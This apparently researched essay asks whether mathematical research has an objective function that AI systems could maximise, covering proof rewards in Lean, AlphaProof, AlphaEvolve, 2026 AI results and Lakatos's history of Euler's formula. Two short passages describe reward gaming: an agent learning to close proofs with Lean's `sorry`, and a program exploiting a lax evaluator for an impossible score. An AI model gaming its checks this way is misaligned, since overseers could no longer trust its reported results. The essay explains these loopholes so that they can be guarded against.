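# Does mathematics have an objective function? Proving theorems, defining problems, and what AI systems can maximise

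## Objective functions and the parts of mathematical research

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which a system tries to make as large as possible. A company planning a delivery van's route might use minus the route's length, so that a 40-kilometre route scores −40, a 35-kilometre route scores −35, and a planning program searches for the route with the highest score. In much of modern artificial intelligence, people write down an objective and a computer adjusts the system to raise its score.

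Part of mathematics has a clear objective function. Once somebody has fixed a precise statement, a program can check a proposed proof of it and award 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. But mathematicians also decide which statements deserve the effort, invent the concepts that go into them, and judge what counts as progress. People disagree about whether any objective function captures that work, and those who say that none does often mean different things.

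### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), an essay on how machines might discover mathematics on their own, uses the standard setup. The learning system, or agent, starts in some state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. By trying different moves, it gradually learns a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state. The objective function covers the whole run rather than a single move. It is the expected, or average, value of the total future reward R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

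If a designer gives an agent in a maze one point for reaching the exit, the reward is extrinsic, because it comes from outside. If the agent instead gets a point for every square it has not visited before, the reward is intrinsic, because the agent's own exploration determines it. Rewarding novelty works well in a maze, where an agent that visits every square must eventually reach the exit. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that it fails in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. Their deliberately silly example joins k statements in pairs with "and", then joins the results in pairs, and so on. The number of statements grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸. After three rounds, ten true statements become about a hundred million, all true but hardly any worth reading.

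An extrinsic reward for each theorem would do no better. Litt (2026) observes in *A beginning for mathematics* that if the goal were to prove theorems, automating it would be trivial, because a computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever, with no attention to what anything meant.

### Conjectures, definitions and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that somebody proposes as true without a proof. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that critics then found counterexamples, including a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0. The corrected formula is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of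 holes, and Henri Poincaré proved it in 1895.

Conjectures are easy to produce. Barkeshli and colleagues describe the purely mechanical method of reversing a known implication, so that "if A then B" becomes the conjecture "if B then A". This turns "every multiple of 4 is even" into "every even number is a multiple of 4", which fails at 2. Such rules can turn a true statement into a false one, but in the right setting their conjectures are true far more often than random statements are.

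A definition names a construction so that people can treat it as one object. Definitions, such as "a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself", are neither true nor false, so no proof check can mark them correct, but they can be more or less useful. Before mathematicians could properly repair Euler's formula, they had to define "hole" precisely enough to count holes. Barkeshli and colleagues explain that a good definition can shorten proofs drastically, but every definition adds to the moves available at each step, so a program searching for proofs has more possibilities to sift through.

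A formal proof is a list of statements in which every entry is either an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits this definition, about a century old, to David Hilbert. In Hilbert's version, the rule is that a list containing both "A" and "if A then B" may continue with "B". For example, if the axioms include "4 is even" and "if 4 is even, then 5 is odd", then those two statements followed by "5 is odd" are a formal proof, which takes no insight to check.

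Proof assistants are programs that check proofs, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives about the smallest possible example: a theorem named `two_eq_two`, the statement `2 = 2`, and a space for the proof. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in the space, and Lean will treat the goal as closed. Anyone who uses Lean's verdict as a reward therefore has to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, or a learning agent will soon learn to use it.

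Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it does not check whether the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If someone states this in Lean using its "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well formed but will never accept a proof of it. The same post reports that of 290 OpenAI results with accompanying Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never said that it did).

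The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows what a full check involves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed four things about the 17 million lines of code: Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and the proof is valid. Sutherland (2026) logged many of the runs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules passed through Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking. The main theorems rest on only three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry` because Lean would record it as an extra axiom. Software can settle the last three points, but experts in Lean and number theory had to read Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis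 and agree that it was the right one.

### Three parts of research

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work, as a test for AI systems. In the accompanying paper, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, divide mathematical research into three parts:

- creating and selecting the questions to study;
- developing theories for approaching them, including new definitions and frameworks;
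- finding answers to the chosen questions and proving them correct.

Their experiment tests only the last, which they call the most well-specified and most measurable, though they do not consider it the most important. They write that most of the important work in modern research lies in figuring out what the question is and building a framework in which somebody can answer it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman's proof was a major achievement, but it depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a process Richard Hamilton invented for deforming them.

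Most of the test's ten questions are lemmas, intermediate steps from larger projects, and it took significant effort to identify them as the crucial steps. The mathematicians had therefore done the first two parts of the job before any AI system was given a question. Even the third part had no automatic score here, because the answers were proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that human experts had to grade.

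Problem definition here means choosing questions, making the concepts they are stated in, and deciding what counts as progress on them. It has drawn attention because AI systems now prove famous open statements. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the 2026 results: a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September, hundreds of further results in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November. They do not dispute the computer check, but they object to the use of the word "proof", which they think should mean something people can share and understand.

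People disagree about which parts of mathematical research remain for humans, and opinions date quickly. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubted in August that AI was better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, but expected this remark to be mainly of historical interest before long. In September Litt thought AI systems were arguably weaker than mathematicians at building theories and asking questions, but he advised against retreating to those skills because models improve faster than universities adapt. At the end of November Aggarwal and colleagues still saw little evidence that AI could pose interesting questions and definitions of its own.

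### Three claims about the missing function

Somebody who says that mathematics has no objective function may be making any of three claims.

Barkeshli and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, unlike in most AI tasks, "it is not known what objective function to optimize" to produce good mathematics. An agent can be rewarded for proving a given statement, but they said that how to reward it for a useful definition, or for exploring in a promising direction, is an open research problem. They are fairly hopeful, though. They picture mathematics as a network of all provable statements, joined by steps of deduction, and think important theorems may stand out in it for objective reasons that a computer could at least approximate.

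The second claim is that no single fixed function could serve as the objective of mathematics, because mathematical values are several or change as the subject grows. Aggarwal and colleagues come close to this claim without asserting it. They find it "unclear whether" the qualities people value in mathematics can become objectives "beyond restricted cases". They also argue that mathematical interest depends on which parts of the subject people have already explored. Litt sees no consensus among mathematicians about their goals, and says that the idea of high-quality mathematics has changed dramatically over time.

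Dependence on history is not enough to establish the second claim, because a fixed rule can take the current state of the subject as an input. For example, scoring a theorem by the number of lines it would save in the current version of Mathlib is a fixed rule, though a given theorem's score may change from year to year. For the claim to hold, either the rule itself must go out of date or mathematicians must hold several values that no fixed weighting combines.

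The third claim is that even a function that predicted what mathematicians value would not determine what they ought to pursue. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, grants that AI can help people explore and evaluate, but holds that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*" because importance is a value people assign, unlike a physical constant. He calls the point categorical, so a more capable machine would not change it. If he is right, mathematicians could learn from an accurate forecast what they are likely to choose, but they would still have to make the choice.

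None of these claims entails another, with one exception. The fact that nobody has found a function is weak evidence that none can exist, since mathematicians wrote proofs for two thousand years before Hilbert defined what a proof is. If "function" means one function good for all time, then its impossibility does imply that nobody has written it down. The implication fails if a function only has to work for a while. Suppose a laboratory found one in 2027 that led its system to excellent mathematics for twenty years, and after that to stale variations. Somebody would then have written down a working function in 2027, even if no fixed function suffices for all time.

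Braverman's claim would still hold if someone found a permanent, perfectly accurate function, much as a perfect forecast of a committee's vote does not determine how its members should vote. It therefore implies neither of the other two claims, and they do not imply it. Someone who thinks that mathematicians ought to pursue whatever they in fact value will reject Braverman's claim, but can consistently accept that nobody has managed to write those values down and that they shift every decade.

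A working example would count against the first claim. Barkeshli and colleagues propose an "acid test", which an agent passes if it keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. They knew of none that had passed. The judges would have to be independent of the function, since otherwise the agent would be assessed by the same standard it was built to maximise. One measure they suggest is how much people later use a concept that an AI found. The function need not refer to interest or beauty. A system that maximised only its accuracy at predicting mathematical text and its success at proofs would still refute the first claim if it began to produce concepts that mathematicians adopted.

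One function, fixed in advance, would be strong evidence against the second claim if it picked out what mathematicians in different fields and periods came to value. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a language model only on mathematics up to some date and comparing its discoveries with what people later found. They also imagine two groups of mathematicians, unable to communicate, who each consult an oracle that can answer very hard questions. If the two groups' mathematics developed in similar ways, something more than local accident would be guiding it, whereas permanent divergence would support the second claim. Agreement would mean little unless the groups had different training, because people from the same graduate schools might well ask the oracle the same questions.

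No degree of predictive success counts against the third claim. To refute it, someone would have to argue that importance is a fact independent of human judgement, so that a machine could be right about it when people are wrong. Chess players defer to engines about the best move because the rules define winning. If important theorems could be identified by their position in the network of provable statements, regardless of who was judging, mathematics would be more like chess than Braverman allows. Someone would still have to explain why that position gives people a reason to spend years on a theorem.

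## Mathematical problems that come with a score

An AI system has something to maximise in two kinds of mathematical problem. In the first, someone fixes a statement and a proof assistant checks each attempted proof. In the second, someone asks for an object, such as an arrangement of points, and writes a formula that gives each candidate a numerical score.

### Rewards for proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, was trained with a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempted proof, depending on whether Lean accepted it. A neural network proposes the next line of a proof, Lean applies it and returns whatever remains to be proved, and a search program explores the more promising branches. When a branch leaves nothing to prove, the proof is complete, and training makes the network more likely to propose lines like those that led there. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad,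 a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and, together with a companion program for geometry, scored enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

The main difficulty is that the reward is sparse, meaning nearly every attempt scores 0. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the system has 10 options at each step. If only one sequence works, random guessing succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. A proof with 19 correct steps and a gap at the end scores 0, the same as one that is wrong from the start. Lean rejects illegal steps, but a legal step may not bring the proof any closer to completion. For example, a system can rewrite x + y as y + x and back again forever.

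DeepMind dealt with this by giving AlphaProof millions of practice statements, from easy to very hard. Early successes on the easy ones improved the network enough to succeed on slightly harder ones. The system could try to prove or disprove a statement, so even a false one was useful practice. When it got stuck on an Olympiad problem, it generated variations of that problem and practised on those.

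Large language models allow a simpler loop, in which the model writes a proof, Lean reports the errors and the model tries again. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran agents of this kind on open problems. Their best agent settled 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

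### Scores for constructions

Some problems ask for the best object of a certain kind, and then even a poor attempt can earn a score. Suppose the task is to place nine points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 unit apart. The score is the number of such pairs. A search could go like this:

1. A language model writes a short program that outputs nine positions. The first version puts them in a row, one unit apart. A second program, the evaluator, runs it and counts 8 pairs.
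2. The model sees this program and its score, and writes several variations. One scatters the points at random and scores 0, so the search drops it. Another makes a 3 × 3 square grid and scores 12.
3. A variation on the grid slides each row half a unit sideways and moves the rows closer together, so that neighbouring points form equilateral triangles. It scores 16.
4. A later version puts three copies of an equilateral triangle at the corners of another, tilted one. It scores 18, which mathematicians have proved to be the maximum for nine points.

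DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) both work this way. They search over programs rather than lists of coordinates, because a short program can describe a large regular object and people can read it. A system whose score climbs from 8 to 12 to 16 gets guidance that a proof search lacks. But the evaluator has to be exact. If it counted any distance between 0.99 and 1.01 as 1, a program could put three tight clusters of three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle and score 27, which is impossible under the real rules.

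*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve mainly as a tool for building objects with good numerical properties rather than a general-purpose solver. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 problems, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team typically spent a day or two on each problem and was not expert in many of the fields.

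In another case, the score did not measure the most interesting result. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians wanted large values of the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain networks of permutations (ways of shuffling a deck of cards). AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2, and the group worked out that the networks it was finding were hypercubes (cubes in higher dimensions). Williamson said that the structure had been "in front of our nose" for 50 years. Maximising the d-invariant led the system to the hypercubes, but people had to recognise that they deserved more attention than the number.

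### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3 across and 4 up is also a distance of 5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those 12 at distance 1.

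With well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. If he is right, then for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Settling the conjecture takes a proof, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and a search can only score arrangements of particular sizes, however large.

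In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced them with richer number systems from algebraic number theory to find many elements of size exactly 1, since adding one of these to a point moves it by one unit. Mathematicians had already counted such elements within a single fixed system. The new step was to use an infinite sequence of systems of growing degree, where the degree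 is the number of coordinates needed to specify an element (two for the Gaussian integers).

People had stated the problem 80 years earlier, and OpenAI's staff chose to test the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model chose which side to argue and which tools to use. Alon and colleagues think that most experts had probably believed the conjecture, which makes the choice to try to disprove it significant. In its written reasoning, the model considered very complicated algebraic arrangements as "a source of possible counterexamples" and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." It produced the mathematical argument in one go, and people then used Codex, another OpenAI tool, to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

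A pass-or-fail reward would score a proof and a disproof of a conjecture equally, because either one settles it completely. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because it would probably have required new insights that people could use elsewhere. Thomas Bloom, one of the experts who examined the argument, gave "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether it had taught people something about discrete geometry. The argument showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected.

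### The Riemann hypothesis

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, but people also guided the work on it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the problem and steered the company's AI, Claude, towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then developed much of the technical argument, including parts in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a machine choosing its own direction than the unit distance disproof, but much stronger evidence of technical ability.

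To make sure that the 17 million lines of Lean proved the right theorem, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with what Alpöge's code proved. They ran the proof checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not run. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound.

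Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that its theorem statements were identical to the original's and that six separate checkers accepted it. A reward of 1 for a valid proof gives both versions the same score. Subtracting points for length would favour the shorter one, but a shorter proof is not necessarily more readable. The edition that Sernau's group calls "readable" has about 300,000 lines.

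The name of a famous problem may refer to more than one mathematical statement. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes OpenAI's 166-page proof of September 2026 as addressing one formulation of it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem on the day the Riemann proof appeared. Somebody has to decide which version counts before a program can award a point for "solving Navier–Stokes".

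### First Proof

First Proof, the project that separates proving from choosing questions and building theories, ran a more formal test in May and June 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). It gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. At least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that needed at most minor revisions.

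Before the test began, the organisers chose problems whose proofs needed a nonstandard insight but took up at most eight pages. Someone working on an open problem does not know whether a proof that short exists. The organisers also tried the problems on several models beforehand and dropped two that turned out to be close to results in the literature.

The systems were free to choose their methods. On three problems they found arguments unlike the human ones, and their new approach to one of these, a problem about random processes, impressed the referees. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof the contributor had already published for a similar question. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees often complained that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments".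 Lean would reject a proof with such a gap, but these solutions were in ordinary prose, so an expert had to find it.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the same problems. An AI model judged nine of the solutions complete, and the tenth was only a partial result. This total is not comparable with the referees' seven, because a different grader can produce a very different total.

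In October, First Proof (2026) reported a third batch, in which five systems attempted ten new problems. The best system in both rounds was ProofCouncil, academic software that calls AI models many times and checks their work.

| | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Penalty for a wrong solution | none | score can be negative |
| ProofCouncil | 7 solved, $3,200 | 9 solved, $1,888 |
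| OpenAI's model on its own | 5 solved, $117 | 7 solved, $36 |

Not counting flaws in citation and exposition, every problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, advises against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring rules changed.

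The new penalty changes what a system should do when it is unsure. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a system never has a reason to leave a problem blank. If a wrong proof instead loses 1 point, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. The organisers wanted to discourage wrong proofs, which take up an expert's time. The chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

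### Success rates on open problems

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of ability unless we also know how many problems the system tried. Tao described the successes he had seen up to early 2026 as scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, it also gave the total number of problems posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so AI systems do not seem to succeed mainly by refuting conjectures, as the unit distance result might suggest.

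*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixed the list of problems in advance. From 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the other four systems scored 0%. This does not contradict the October figures, since the problems and the models were different. It shows that a problem with a precise statement and a perfect checker can still be hard, even for systems that solve most of First Proof's problems. Bloom's selection also gave the benchmark its value, because without it a system could have earned the same points on open problems that hardly anyone cares about.

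### The comparison with Go

Some people expect AI to do to mathematics what it did to the board game Go. In Boston Review, the number theorist Michael Harris describes a version of this argument circulating among mathematicians. According to this argument, DeepMind's AlphaZero solved Go after people said AI never could, and mathematics is also a game, so AI will solve mathematics too.

Harris objects that the conclusion does not follow, because the argument lacks a premise that whatever is true of one game is true of every other. The same reasoning would show that football is played with black and white stones, because Go is and both are games. He also doubts that mathematics is a game. Mathematicians talk about playing, and Harris quotes Pierre Deligne, who chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". But people can play for enjoyment in this way without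 rules or a winner.

The argument works if we add the premise that AI can come to outperform people at any game with fixed rules, an automatic verdict and unlimited practice. Proving a fixed statement in Lean is such a game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, the moves are the legal steps, and the player wins when nothing remains. AlphaProof's learning method comes from AlphaZero, and the results of 2026 make the added premise more plausible for proofs than it was when AlphaZero mastered Go.

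Proof search still differs from Go in having no opponent and no natural end, which makes its reward sparse. A game of Go ends after a few hundred moves, and a system that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so it gets useful feedback from the start. A system rewarded for settling a mathematical statement may also always score 0, because some statements can't be settled from the axioms it uses. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this is true of any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list.

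"Solve" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero plays Go better than people do, but nobody has worked out perfect play on the full board. AI could likewise become better than every mathematician at proving theorems while most hard problems stayed open.

The repaired argument applies only after someone has chosen a statement to prove, because until then there is no verdict to learn from. It gives no reason to expect AI to be good or bad at choosing which statements to prove.

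## How questions and definitions are made

Requiring statements to be true barely narrows the choice. Joining a few true statements with "and" soon yields millions more, which teach nothing to anyone who knows the original few. A system that earns a point for every new theorem can therefore score very well without producing any mathematics that people want. Forbidding "and" would not prevent this, because the system could instead prove 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on. A better rule, one of ten criteria that Barkeshli and colleagues set for a machine that discovers mathematics, is to count a theorem as new only if it is hard to prove from results the system already has. This rule removes both tricks but rewards difficulty for its own sake. Factoring a random 300-digit number can take a huge amount of computation, and there are far more such numbers than anyone could want factored.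 The criteria also require the machine to identify a few of its results as particularly interesting and explain why, so its designer still has to know what makes a result interesting.

### Poincaré on choice

The same difficulty led Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique*, a chapter of his 1908 book *Science and Method*, to describe invention as "discernment, choice". Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, he wrote, but the combinations are endless and most are of no interest. He qualified the word "choice" because the useless combinations hardly ever come to a mathematician's mind. A lifetime would be too short to look through them all, as a shopper looks through samples.

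Poincaré supported this with memories of his own work. As he stepped onto a bus during a geological excursion, he suddenly realised that the transformations he had used to define a new family of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He supposed that the mind forms many combinations of ideas unconsciously and that only the harmonious ones, selected by a sense of beauty, become conscious. He called this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mostly recollection, though he thought most replies to a survey of mathematicians supported it.

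Poincaré (1908), in *The future of Mathematics*, judged which combinations are worth having by how much thought they save. Once somebody had recorded that 6 × 7 = 42, nobody needed to work it out by counting again. The best results show that things people had thought unrelated have the same form, and a new word may be enough to show this. Once mathematicians had the term "uniform convergence", for example, they no longer had to repeat a long argument that had come up throughout the subject.

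Poincaré concluded that no machine could do this work, because the rules of choice are "felt rather than formulated" and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. His premise supports the claim that nobody has written down an objective function for mathematics. But a machine could still choose well, because it can learn from examples a rule that nobody can state, as face-recognition programs do. Machines already choose well when the problem is fixed. Poincaré thought that the most fertile combinations often join distant fields, and OpenAI's model found such a combination when it applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, although the question came from Erdős.

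### Euler's formula and the picture frame

The history of V − E + F = 2 shows people choosing a question and then changing it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who made this history famous, presents it in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) as a classroom argument between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. In footnotes, he reports which real mathematicians took each side.

Euler began by trying to classify polyhedra. Polygons can be classified by their number of sides, but counting faces does not work for solids, since a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six faces. Euler therefore counted vertices and edges as well. He introduced a new word for "edge" because the old one meant the side of a flat figure.

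René Descartes had been one line of algebra away from the formula more than a century earlier. He knew that the number of angles on all the faces of a solid is 2F + 2V − 4, and that it is also twice the number of edges. Together these give 2E = 2F + 2V − 4, which rearranges to V − E + F = 2. Lakatos argues that Descartes saw no point in combining them because he still thought in terms of angles and faces. If so, finding the formula required somebody to regard edges as worth counting.

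In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof, which works like this for a cube:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so V − E + F is now 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each face that is not a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1. There are now 10 triangles.
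3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Restoring the missing face gives 2. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this proved the formula for every polyhedron, but there were counterexamples. In a friend's mineral collection, Simon Lhuilier noticed opaque crystals inside transparent ones. A cube inside a cube gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier also described the picture frame. A square frame with a sloping front and back has edges where its four bars meet at the corners. Each bar has 4 faces, which makes 16, and the frame has 16 vertices and 32 edges, so V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Cauchy's proof fails for the frame at its first step, because the surface still wraps around the hole after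 a face is removed and cannot be flattened without tearing.

Some mathematicians refused to call the frame a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. As the later parts of *Proofs and Refutations* describe, de Jonquières argued in 1890 that a true polyhedron could not have a tunnel containing a point through which every plane cuts the surface in two separate polygons. This is not illogical, but each new counterexample needs a new clause in the definition. One of Lakatos's pupils sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The theorem would then always hold, and there would be nothing left to investigate. According to a footnote, Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested essentially this in 1860.

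Another response is to accept the frame as a polyhedron and restrict the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The restricted theorem is true, but it excludes many polyhedra that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block, for which 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. A less drastic restriction is to list the exceptions, but then somebody has to know that the list is complete. Lhuilier seems to have been sure that his was, but he had missed two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along an edge, for which 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Hessel noticed this exception twenty years later.

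A third possibility is to change the formula. One pupil glues two ordinary solids together at a face. Each solid has V − E + F = 2, so their values add up to 4. The two glued faces disappear, and the vertices and edges around them merge in equal numbers, which leaves the total unchanged. The new solid therefore has 4 − 2 = 2. But if the solids are U-shaped and the pupil glues them together at both ends, they form a picture frame. Four faces disappear, giving 4 − 4 = 0. Gluing another U to the frame at both ends makes a second hole and gives 0 + 2 − 4 = −2. Each hole lowers the total by 2, so the corrected formula is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes.

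### Why mathematicians counted holes

All three responses produce true theorems: the one about convex polyhedra, the one with g in it, and the original one with "polyhedron" defined more narrowly, as in monster-barring. A proof checker would accept any of them, so mathematicians must have chosen between them for some other reason.

One reason for the new term was that it turned an exception into an instance of a rule. Poincaré thought that exceptions do harm because they hide laws, and that a well-chosen term can often remove the exceptions. He gave the example of negative numbers, which make subtraction work even when the second number is larger than the first. Similarly, the gluing argument explains why the frame gives 0 and predicts the value for a solid with any number of holes.

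Cauchy's proof failed in general, but it also showed what the formula was about. The proof doesn't require flat faces or straight edges, so it works equally well for the countries on a globe, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped. Hardly anybody before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron. Lakatos uses the term "proof-generated" for concepts that people find by asking what a proof needs. Here the concept was a surface that can be stretched into a sphere, and it replaced the old idea of a solid with flat faces. One pupil remarks that the old problem disappeared and new ones emerged.

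Covering more cases was not enough to make a formula better. Suppose the frame's front and back are flat and each counts as a single ring-shaped face. Then V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the frame now satisfies Euler's formula but is a counterexample to 2 − 2g. Adding a term to the formula can allow for ring-shaped faces, and another adjustment can allow for cavities. Lakatos's pupils call these generalisations cheap. One pupil objects that depth is only a matter of taste and asks who decides where to stop. Another replies that mathematics should have critics, as literature does.

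In this case, the taste has a mathematical reason. Drawing lines across the flat frame's corners removes its ring-shaped faces and changes the total from 2 to 0, but no such redrawing can remove the hole. The number of holes is therefore a property of the shape, while the number of ring-shaped faces depends on how its surface is divided.

Mathematicians still had to say exactly what a hole is. In the 1890s Poincaré developed an answer, homology, which starts from closed loops. On a cube, every loop of edges is the boundary of some patch of faces. On a frame, a loop that runs around the opening does not bound a patch, and neither does a loop around one of the bars. Two loops count as the same if together they bound a patch, and by this rule the frame has two independent loops. A set of edges can be recorded as a list of numbers, so one can count the independent loops by solving linear equations.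 In a later chapter by Lakatos, a pupil restates Euler's conjecture in these terms, using vector algebra.

The general rule is that V − E + F equals the number of separate pieces of surface, minus the number of independent loops, plus the number of regions the surface encloses. It holds as long as no face has a hole in it, and it covers all the earlier counterexamples:

| Solid | V − E + F | Pieces − loops + regions |
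|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Square picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Cube inside a cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 |

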